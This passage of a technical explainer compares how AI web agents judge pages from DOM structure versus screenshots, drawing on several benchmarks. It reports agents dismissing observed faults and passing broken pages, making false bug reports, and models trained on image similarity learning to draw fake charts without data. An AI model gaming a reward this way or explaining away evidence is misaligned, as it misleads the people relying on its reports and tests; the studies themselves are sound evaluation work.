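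The first two columns are averages over all the applications, and a bug-free application counts as 100% if the agent reports nothing and 0% if it reports anything. Code review scored 0% on all 23 bug-free applications because the agent reported bugs in every one. On the 79 faulty applications alone, the agent found about 46% of the known bugs by reading the code, 41% with browser scripts and 31% with mouse and keyboard, assuming that it reported no bugs in the applications it passed. Running the page helped the agent discard suspected bugs that never appeared in practice, but it did not help the agent find more of the known bugs than reading the code did.

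Most of these results come from single runs. When Hong and colleagues repeated the test with browser scripts five times, the score for bugs found averaged 40.64%, with a standard deviation of 2.19 points. The scripts' lead over mouse and keyboard is large compared with that variation, but their lead over code review is less certain. Some reports marked "incorrect" may describe real bugs that nobody had confirmed.

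Opus 4.6 was also tested, on applications it had written itself. It found 41.55% of the known bugs, about as many as its successor, and 48.20% of its reports were correct.

### Why this does not compare structure with pixels

The agent received a screenshot every turn in both browser tests, so the table does not simply compare the DOM with the screen. The tests differed mainly in how the agent acted. A script can click a button by name, whereas an agent using the mouse has to work out the button's coordinates, and Hong and colleagues attribute much of the DOM's lead of about ten points to that difference.

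Scripts also let an agent reach states that are hard to reach through normal interaction. In one space shooter, a boss appears after two minutes. GPT-5.5 added a few lines to the game's code to expose its internal variables, then set the clock to 119.95 seconds so that the boss appeared a moment later. It found that the first enemy shot down earned double points and that bullets from the boss fight carried over into the next round. The game draws everything on a canvas, so the DOM contained almost nothing about it, and clicking through the game would have taken far longer.

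In another application, a user could not delete a single measurement from a 3D model. An agent traced this to `pointer-events: none` on the measurement's label, which made its delete button unclickable. A screenshot would show the button but not why it did nothing.

Code review differs from the other two methods in even more ways, because the agent sees neither a running page nor its DOM. The researchers would have to give an agent the same scripts with and without screenshots to isolate the effect of pixels. Isolating the effect of structure would require withholding the text that scripts return while keeping the screenshots and the means of clicking.

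### The countdown with eight digits

One of the applications is a countdown timer made of flipping cards, each of which should show one digit. A missing CSS rule left two digits stacked on top of each other in every cell. Opus 4.7 tested it with scripts and screenshots:

1. The screenshot showed the doubled digits.
2. The agent fast-forwarded the timer and read the text of the cells. It got eight pieces of text where the design called for four.
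3. It decided that it had read the page in the middle of a flip, when the old and new digits are both present.
4. It ran a script that watches the DOM for changes, which confirmed that the cards were flipping.
5. It passed the page and reported no bugs.

The query correctly found eight pieces of text in the DOM, and the agent noticed that this was too many. Hong and colleagues attribute the failure to the reasoning that followed. They classify the case as "mirage reasoning", in which an agent reasons its way into dismissing what it has observed.

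The count may have been weaker evidence than it seems, though. Developers often build a flipping card from two halves, each containing the whole digit:

```html
<div class="card">
  <div class="top">5</div>
  <div class="bottom">5</div>
</div>
```

CSS hides the lower part of one 5 and the upper part of the other, so a user sees a single digit. A script that reads the text gets both because `innerText` ignores clipping. If this timer worked the same way, four correctly displayed cards would also have returned eight digits. The missing CSS rule would have changed how the timer looked but not how many digits the script returned, so no text query could have distinguished a broken timer from a working one.

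Either way, the screenshot contained the evidence the agent needed, and the agent had a theory it could have tested. If the extra digits belonged to a flip, they would disappear when the flip ended. The agent could have checked this in one more step, using its tool for waiting and taking another screenshot. Instead, it tested whether the cards flipped at all, which they would have done whether or not the digits were broken.

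The theory had some basis, because the software took each screenshot only a tenth of a second after the agent's scripts finished, which is soon enough to catch an animation. But the agent's instructions told it to give the screenshot the highest priority and not to dwell on the page's internal state. Telling the model to trust the pixels was not enough, as in Zhang and colleagues' clicking experiments.

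Hong and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake. On a gardening shop with no known bugs, Opus 4.7 reported three: the basket emptied one click too late after an order, stock levels didn't fall after a sale, and long product names ended in an ellipsis. Nothing in the application's guide required different behaviour, and the shortened names were part of the design.

### Newer models, with screenshots only

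Several releases have since overtaken the newest models in the CATTest results, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A more recent benchmark, *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), tested seven agents, two of them running Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 web applications with 95 known defects. The agents saw screenshots and acted by giving coordinates, with no access to the DOM or the accessibility tree. Scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable because the applications, bugs and tools differ.

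To make the defects realistic, the researchers collected 3,595 bug fixes from open-source projects and derived 26 patterns from them. One pattern, based on 34 fixes, is a menu covered by another element or cut off by its container. A language model then wrote similar bugs into working applications. A program carried out the same steps on the original and altered versions, and a second model compared the screenshots. The researchers kept a defect only if its symptom showed on the screen, which excluded overlaps with no visible effect.

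Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the defects. The same model in a simpler program found 42.1%, and the other five models found between 6.3% and 27.4%. Wang and colleagues traced where the two Opus agents lost the rest:

| Opus 5.5 running in | Reached the defect's location | Triggered it, once there | Recognised it, once triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 94.7% | 87.8% | 87.3% |
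| The simpler program | 83.2% | 81.2% | 61.5% |

The two agents differed most in recognizing that something was wrong. One was much better at it, although both used the same model and the same kind of evidence. Claude Code has its own planning and memory, which may help an agent remember what it expected to happen.

Some of the missed defects resemble the countdown case. In one application, a dialog stays open after the user creates an item, when it should close. One agent noticed this but assumed that the developer wanted users to create several items in a row. Another agent entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter "works normally". Neither agent had access to the DOM, so agents can explain away a fault without querying the page's structure, although a query can supply a convenient explanation.

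Claude Code found 33 of the 39 display defects, such as a text field too narrow for its contents, but only 36 of the 56 defects in how the page responds. It did worst on defects that appear only on a later screen, finding half of them. In one example, a user creates a storage folder, and a screenshot taken right afterward would show the correct name in the list, but the activity log on another page shows a different name.

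The main score does not penalise extra reports, because the applications may have bugs of their own besides the 95. It therefore measures how many defects agents miss but does not account for false reports.

Wang and colleagues also gave the 69 correct reports to Claude Code to repair, and it fixed 67. The other two repairs were arguably reasonable but differed from the original application. An agent that can nearly always fix an accurately described bug would probably also "repair" a layout that had nothing wrong with it, which makes false reports more harmful.

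### How much visual feedback adds

*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests visual feedback more directly. Agents used PySide6, a Python toolkit for building interfaces, to recreate 984 desktop applications from screenshots and written instructions. An application counted as solved if it passed every check on its elements, colours, layout and responses to clicks. A separate model scored its resemblance to the original from 0 to 1.

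VF-Coder, the researchers' system for testing and repairing applications, uses three agents. One plans, another operates the running application and looks for faults on the screen, and a third edits the code. Gemini 3 Flash solved 21.68% of the tasks on its first attempt and 28.29% with VF-Coder, while its visual score rose from 0.4284 to 0.5584.

Some of that improvement would come from any second attempt, so Liu and colleagues removed the visual feedback one stage at a time:

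| Looking for faults | Repairing them | Tasks solved | Visual score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text only | 24.79% | 0.5193 | $0.135 |
| Screenshots | Text only | 27.64% | 0.5390 | $0.196 |
| Screenshots | Screenshots | 28.29% | 0.5584 | $0.206 |

Nearly half of the gain in solved tasks came without any screenshots of the running application. Using screenshots to look for faults added 2.85 percentage points, or about 28 tasks. Showing a screenshot of the fault to the agent that repaired it added only 0.65 points, though both steps raised the visual score by about the same amount. Once a fault has been seen, a written description is apparently enough to repair it in most cases.

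Text was better for fixing applications that failed to start, which leave an error message but no screen to look at. Cursor's command-line agent, which worked without seeing the running application, cut the share of such failures from 25.20% to 1.59%, compared with 4.47% for VF-Coder.

The text-only agent in this experiment read source code and ran commands, but it did not query the positions of elements in the running application, as a web agent would through the DOM. The results show that screenshots provide information beyond code and error messages, but a good set of structural checks might have found some of the same faults with fewer resources.

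### Turning overlap into a training reward

Developers can also use geometry in training to teach a model to avoid overlaps before anyone tests the page. In *AesCode*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write slides, posters and dashboards in HTML. During training, each model wrote eight versions of a page, which programs and a vision model scored. The training then made the higher-scoring versions more likely.

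One of the seven scores concerns text. For each phrase that the page must contain, the program calculates:

```text
score = 1 if the phrase is in the HTML, otherwise 0
        × area covered by the text boxes / sum of their areas
        × average share of each box inside the page
```

The middle factor penalizes overlap. It counts shared area once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so it equals 1 when no text boxes overlap and falls as overlap increases.

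This factor measures how much the boxes overlap, not whether anyone can see it. Suppose the text boxes on a poster have a total area of 120,000 square pixels. In one version, a heading's box overlaps the paragraph below by 3,600 square pixels, all of it blank space beneath the letters, as in an earlier example. In another version, a product code runs over the price next to it and makes both unreadable, but the shared area is only 1,200 square pixels:

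| Version | Overlap factor | What a user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Blank parts of two boxes overlap | 116,400 / 120,000 = 0.97 | Nothing wrong |
| A code covers a price | 118,800 / 120,000 = 0.99 | Two unreadable pieces of text |

The harmless version gets the lower score. A designer's deliberate overlaps, such as a large pale number behind a title, would lower it too.

The training method can magnify a loss as small as 0.03. It converts each score into a distance from the average of the eight versions, measured in standard deviations. If seven versions score 1.00 and one scores 0.97, that one is about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, just as it would be if it had scored 0.50. Within this score, an invisible overlap could therefore count as heavily as a missing headline. The method then averages the result with the other scores that apply to the page, which reduces the effect.

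Another score penalises elements that extend past the edge of the page. The program leaves out hidden and decorative elements, but it might still penalise a wide photograph in a frame with `overflow: hidden` for the part the browser doesn't draw.

Checks of geometry and code can also miss faults that are obvious when you look at the page. Gao and colleagues show a page built by GPT-5.5 in which a band of text covers much of a chart. The program that checks charts gave the page full marks because the code contained the chart with the right data.

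For this reason, one of the seven scores comes from a vision model that looks at the finished page and answers about 14 yes-or-no questions, always including whether anything unintentionally overlaps or covers something else. When the researchers trained the smaller model on checks of the code and geometry alone, it scored 90.47 on checks of that kind and 66.59 on visual quality. Training it on all seven scores gave 90.07 and 75.80, so a developer who looked only at the programmatic checks would have preferred the version that looked worse.

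Gao and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them only for how closely their pages matched a reference image, which caused a different problem. Before this training, the model produced working charts on 73 of the 89 pages that called for a chart or data table. Afterward, three versions of it did so on only 15, 8 and 26. They had learned to draw shapes that looked like charts but contained no data.

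### Choosing the evidence for each claim

*WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark of 442 web-building tasks, avoids relying on either source for everything. For each task, the researchers list the states that the page should have and the actions that lead from one to another. An agent carries out each action while a program records changes to the DOM and takes a screenshot before and after. A language model then judges each claim from the kind of evidence that suits it:

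| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A "Saving" message appeared during the action | The record of DOM changes |
| The checkout button is now disabled | The DOM at the end |
| The list is in its new order | The two screenshots |
| The panel opened | The two screenshots |

The DOM record is useful for detecting brief messages, which can come and go between two screenshots, and states such as "disabled", which a designer may show with only a slightly paler grey. The judge uses the screenshots to decide what has changed for the user. If part of a list is out of view, the judge may use only the part that is fully visible.

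An action passes only if every claim about it holds. If the judge can't tell, for example because two elements match the description, it must answer "uncertain", which does not count as a pass. The agent that tested the countdown could only answer pass or fail, and it found a reason to pass.

In one task, a shopping basket contains a single selected item. When the user deselects it, the total should drop to zero and the checkout button should stop working. On one generated page, the tick disappeared but the old total stayed and the button still worked. A test of the checkbox alone would have passed the page. *WebRISE* found the fault in both the DOM and the screenshots.

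The DOM rules can still lead to errors. If a button has no explicit disabled state, the judge may infer one from a class name such as "disabled" or "inactive". But a class is only a label that style sheets and scripts can refer to, so a button with that class might look and work like any other.

A page's appearance was a poor guide to whether it worked. When one Qwen model was given instructions with a text outline of the layout, its pages averaged 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality, but only 15.5% of the required actions passed. The best model in the study, GPT-5.5, had a pass rate of at most 65.6%.

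*WebRISE* tested its method's sensitivity by adding 25 faults to working pages. The method detected 16 of them. A simpler method, in which an agent tries a feature and judges whether the expected result appeared, detected 8 if doubtful answers counted as detections and 1 if only a clear "no" counted. The nine faults that *WebRISE* missed were on pages where every listed action had passed.

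## What screenshots miss, and how to combine the evidence

An agent could avoid most of the errors described so far by working only from screenshots, but it would lose information that no image contains and make other errors.

### What structure offers that pixels do not

The shop's ten "Details" links look the same in a screenshot, but the DOM contains each link's address, so an agent can choose the right one before clicking. The DOM also contains the exact characters of a voucher code, where a model reading pixels might mistake a zero for the letter O.

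Page structure also includes the state of controls. In Vardanyan's example of the "Total Weight (kg)" field, the accessibility tree marks the field as focused and required. A screenshot might show these states only as a thin outline and a small asterisk.

An agent that reads the whole tree can also plan beyond the viewport. In Vardanyan's test on a 28-field form, filling in several fields per command took 10 commands and 105 seconds, compared with 38 commands and 245 seconds for one field at a time. An agent that saw only the viewport could group only the fields on the screen.

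References to elements survive layout shifts, as in the delivery notice example, and software can check whether they are out of date. Vardanyan's software adds a version number to each reference, so `1:10` means element 10 in snapshot 1. If the page is now on snapshot 2, the software rejects the click. This prevents the agent from pressing a new "Delete" button that has the same number as an old "Cancel" button. The software can also block any button whose label includes "refund" or "delete" until the user confirms, which is hard to do when it receives only a pair of coordinates.

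Whether page structure takes less input than screenshots depends on how much of it the agent reads. Language models process text in tokens, pieces that are often a few characters long. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) measured the average input per step on WorkArena's office tasks. The average was 6,720 tokens with the accessibility tree, 7,446 with the tree and screenshots, and 56,653 with HTML. Adding screenshots to the tree therefore took only about 700 more tokens, far fewer than switching to HTML.

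However, structure is easier to update. In *Region4Web*, Kwon and Lee (2026) analysed recorded tasks on 137 websites and found that 52.9% of the steps within a page added or removed no DOM elements. An agent can therefore work from just the changes. When Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the changes from the last nine steps instead of nine complete trees, its input fell from 39,011 to 13,670 tokens and its success rate stayed at 58.8%.

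### How a screenshot can mislead

A model may not receive the screenshot at its original size. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shrank large screenshots on their servers without telling the user. Anthropic's limit was 1,568 pixels. For a screenshot 2,560 pixels wide, that gives:

```text
scale                     = 1,568 / 2,560 = 0.6125
x=784 in the small image  = 784 / 0.6125  = 1,280 in the original
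24-pixel calendar cell    = 24 × 0.6125   ≈ 15 pixels
```

If the agent's software doesn't convert the coordinates back, a click meant for x=1,280 lands 496 pixels too far to the left.

Shrinking a screenshot also removes detail from small elements, as *RankGround* (2026) notes. Even in a full-size screenshot, a model may represent these elements poorly. The model behind *GUI-Actor* (2025) processes images in squares 28 pixels across, and a 10-pixel icon fills only 13% of one. In *MEGA-GUI* (2025), enlarging the relevant part of the screenshot threefold raised pointing accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Enlarging an image adds no detail, so the model must have had trouble using detail already there.

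Models often misplace clicks. Jahin and Parvez gave 19 models pairs of instructions in which changing a relation, such as "left of" to "right of", changed the correct target. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked inside the target about 31% of the time. Across models, 60% to 92% of clicks landed on neither of the two possible targets, so the main problem was finding the elements, not telling left from right. Marking the two possible targets in the image raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30% to 87%.

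The numbered boxes that some agents draw on screenshots help in a similar way, but they have to mark every possible target, not just two. Vardanyan found that the labels on a calendar's 24-pixel cells overlapped so much that the image was unreadable.

Jahin and Parvez showed models generated screenshots and asked them to pick either a visible element or one partly covered by a pop-up. Even among clicks that landed on one of the two, the models' choices were not significantly better than chance. A model may therefore fail to use the evidence that a banner covers a button, even when the screenshot shows it.

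*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking page behind a privacy dialog like the shop's cookie banner. An agent using screenshots recognised the dialog but kept clicking in the wrong place until it ran out of steps. An agent using the accessibility tree didn't realise that the dialog blocked the page and tried to use the form behind it. The researchers' program looked for newly added elements and words such as "cookie", then listed the dialog separately from the background. With that list, the agent dealt with the dialog and continued.

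Models can also report things that aren't on the screen. In an example from *HalluClear* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL reported a back arrow in the bottom left corner of a screen that had none, and tried to click it. On a web page, a hit test at that point could have cast doubt on the arrow by finding no button there.

A single screenshot also can't show whether a progress bar is moving, or that an error message disappeared a second earlier.

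A full-page screenshot may also have to be shrunk to fit the model's size limit. If a page is 7,200 pixels tall and the limit is 1,568, text 16 pixels high shrinks to about 3.5 pixels. The screenshot also shows a view that no user gets. The shop's cookie banner stays at the top of the window, so it covers part of whatever the user scrolls to, but a full-page screenshot usually shows it once, at the top, and leaves everything below it uncovered. Photographs that load only when the user scrolls to them may be missing.

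### Comparing agents with different inputs

Several studies have run the same model with different inputs. Takeshita and colleagues used 358 tasks from OSWorld, most of them in desktop programs. *EntWorld* (2026) used six business systems, such as customer databases and equipment records. Enomoto and colleagues used 330 WorkArena tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

| Study and model | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Both |
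|---|---|---|---|
| Takeshita and colleagues: Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.6% | 7.0% | Not tested |
| *EntWorld*: Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 27.2% | 10.7% | 22.3% |
| *EntWorld*: the same model after training | 35.2% | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Enomoto and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | Not tested | 53.6% |
| Enomoto and colleagues: GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | Not tested | 59.7% |

Models did better with the tree than with the screenshot wherever researchers tested each alone, but those tests used only fairly small models, which may be poor at pointing. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

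Having both sources helped only some models. In *EntWorld*, the original model did worse with both than with the tree alone, while the trained version gained 18.5 points. The trained version learned from successful runs in the same business systems, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar sites.

The models diverged even more with HTML. GPT-5.1 completed 73.3% of the WorkArena tasks with HTML, well above its results with the tree. But the much smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% with the tree to 27.6% with HTML, partly because it more often named elements that didn't exist. So models can invent elements whether they are reading text or images.

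The HTML in this test included `z-index` values, and other elements blocked fewer clicks. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that stronger models used these values to work out which elements were on top. Comparing `z-index` values can give the wrong answer, as the sale notice with a value of 9999 showed, but it may have been right often enough to help.

Shortening the HTML saves time but can remove something essential. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), Enomoto, Obara and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a page whose removal made an agent fail. In 80% of the WorkArena cases, that part was a single tag, attribute or piece of text. Their best filter made each step 2.2 times faster but kept only 84% of the original success rate.

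The software around the model can matter as much as the input. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 hospital administration tasks. Using screenshots alone, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 36.3% of the tasks with Anthropic's own computer-use tool but only about 15% with the researchers' software. Within the researchers' software, agents generally did better with accessibility trees than with screenshots, but the benchmark's trees had clean, stable identifiers that real hospital systems rarely provide. *OS-Omni* uses screenshots for its main test partly because trees can be incomplete or unavailable.

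Seeing what users see also exposes an agent to dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), the model GLM-4.5V completed 46.7% of tasks with marked screenshots and 41.7% with the accessibility tree. But the dark patterns worked on it 65% of the time with screenshots and 45% of the time with the tree.

### Shrinking the DOM

*Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) tested whether a shortened DOM could replace screenshots. Its program, D2Snap, merges nested containers, rewrites formatted text more compactly, and drops the sentences and attributes that seem least important. It keeps buttons, links and form fields.

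The researchers took 18 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, and saved 52 page states from them. For each state, GPT-4o had to name the elements needed to make progress. An answer counted as correct if it included all of them, even if it also included others.

| What GPT-4o received | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain screenshot | 0% | 2,294 |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes, and a text list of the numbered elements | 65% | 3,754 |
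| The text list alone | 63% | 1,461 |
| Original DOM, cut off at about 8,000 tokens | 38% | 8,121 |
| D2Snap, with all containers merged | 67% | 7,178 |
| D2Snap, best three versions | 73% | 17,358 to 24,352 |

The best versions beat the marked screenshot by 8 points, or about four of the 52 page states. That is too few to show which is better. With plain screenshots, GPT-4o had to give coordinates accurate to within about 10 pixels, so its 0% score doesn't mean that it couldn't see the page.

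Adding the picture itself to the text list raised the score by only 2 points. But the test involved choosing which elements to use, not judging what a user could see, and a list of elements may be enough to make that choice. D2Snap also deletes canvas elements and style sheets as unimportant, so its output would be poor evidence of how a page looks. Like other scripts, it can't read frames from other sites, whereas a screenshot includes whatever they display.

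### Government websites in 166 countries

*RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda of the World Bank, 2026) compared the two approaches on a much wider range of sites. Agents had to find out how to get a birth certificate in each of 166 countries, stopping where the site asked for a login. Four models read the DOM, and three used screenshots.

The results are scores from 0 to 10, not success rates. Each agent rated the site on six criteria, such as how easily it could find the service, and another model checked the scores against a log of the agent's steps.

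DOM agents gave higher marks in 83 countries and visual agents in 82, with one tie. The average difference was 0.06 points, but visual agents gave much higher marks in Israel, Cambodia, Bahrain and Peru, and DOM agents gave much higher marks in Estonia, New Zealand, Nigeria and Kyrgyzstan. According to Jordan and colleagues, DOM agents struggle with pages that depend heavily on scripts, while visual agents struggle with low contrast, ambiguous layouts and controls that look usable but are broken.

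The two groups also used different software, so the near-equal averages don't prove that the two sources are equally good. But the differences between countries suggest that an agent stuck with one source should try the other.

### Which evidence to use

The best evidence depends on the question:

| Question | Check first | Then confirm with |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on the page? | The DOM, including any frames and shadow roots the tool can read | A screenshot, for words in images and canvases |
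| Is it displayed? | A current screenshot, cropped to the element's position | The DOM, for the exact text |
| Is it covered? | Hit tests at several points | The cropped screenshot, because some covers let clicks through |
| Can it be clicked? | Whether it is enabled, and a hit test just before the click | What changes after the click |
| Was it saved? | The saved record | The same record, reopened in a separate session |
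| Does the layout look broken? | Screenshots at several window widths | Bounding boxes, to locate and measure the fault |

Page structure is often better evidence that an element is hidden than that it is visible. If a message has `display: none`, the agent doesn't need a screenshot to know that the user can't see it. But a message can have a normal bounding box and pass every visibility test and still not be visible, so the agent has to check a screenshot.

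Models tend to copy text from the structure, so an agent's software can ask the model to read the cropped screenshot before showing it the DOM's text, then compare the two answers. This resembles the consistency gate, which also checks an element's pixels before a click. The software should capture the screenshot and the structural data as close together in time as possible and record the time, window size and scroll position of each.

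### Checking 200 elements for overlaps

Suppose an agent has to check a page with 200 elements for overlaps that a user can see. The most direct method is to run Verve's opacity comparison, which takes about 4 seconds, on every pair:

```text
number of pairs      = 200 × 199 / 2      = 19,900
time for all pairs   = 19,900 × 4 seconds = 79,600 seconds, about 22 hours
time for 40 pairs    = 40 × 4 seconds     = 160 seconds, under 3 minutes
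```

Geometry can reduce the list to 40 pairs:

1. Measure all 200 bounding boxes at the same scroll position.
2. Calculate the shared area of every pair, which takes a fraction of a second. Suppose 600 pairs overlap.
3. Remove the 520 pairs in which one element is inside the other in the DOM, such as a button and its label.
4. Remove 25 pairs that overlap by less than 2 pixels in width or height, and 15 whose overlap is outside the viewport.
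5. Run the opacity comparison on the remaining 40.

If 79% of these overlaps were invisible, as with ReDeCheck's collisions, about eight would be visible. Some of those could be deliberate, such as a number on a basket icon, so a person or a vision model would have to check each one.

The filter matters even more on larger pages. Kwon and Lee found an average of 2,473 DOM nodes per page, which gives about 3.1 million pairs. Testing them all at 4 seconds each would take more than 140 days.

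But the filter can miss several kinds of fault:

- Shadows and overflowing text can cover a neighbour even when the boxes don't overlap.
- Step 3 can remove a real fault, such as a badge inside a button that covers the button's own text.
- The bars of a chart on a canvas, or the words in an image, have no boxes to compare.
- Some overlaps appear only at another window width, after scrolling, or when a menu opens.
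- White text on a white background, a missing picture or a badly aligned column may involve no overlap at all.

The agent should therefore also look at a whole screenshot at each important window width. This adds only a few model queries, but it won't find every problem, as the bugs that agents missed in CATTest showed.

### Wording a finding without a screenshot

Sometimes an agent has only structural evidence, because its tool can't take screenshots or it has already left the page. It can still report what it found, as long as it doesn't turn a measurement into a claim about what the user sees:

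| Evidence | Overstated | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Two icons' boxes overlap | "The icons overlap." | "The icons' bounding boxes overlap by 8 × 48 pixels. This may not be visible." |
| The accessibility tree lists a button | "The page shows an 'Add to basket' button." | "The accessibility tree lists an 'Add to basket' button." |
| The HTML contains an error message | "The payment failed." | "The HTML contains a declined-card message, but I don't know whether it is displayed." |
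| The server returns a new total | "The page now shows £24." | "The server returned a total of £24. The page may still show the old total." |

A full report should include the conditions of the check, the result, and what would answer the remaining question. For the shop's page, an agent could write:

> In a window 1,280 pixels wide, the bounding box of "Add to basket" is entirely inside the cookie banner's. A hit test at the button's centre returned the banner, so a click there would not reach the button. I haven't seen a screenshot, so I can't tell whether the button is visible. A screenshot of the top 150 pixels would show whether it is.

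If the user has asked the agent to repair the layout, it should get that screenshot before editing any CSS.

The agent doesn't need to hedge findings about the page structure itself, because the DOM is the right evidence for them. For example, it can report that the link for the steel trowel has the hand fork's address, or that a form field has no label.
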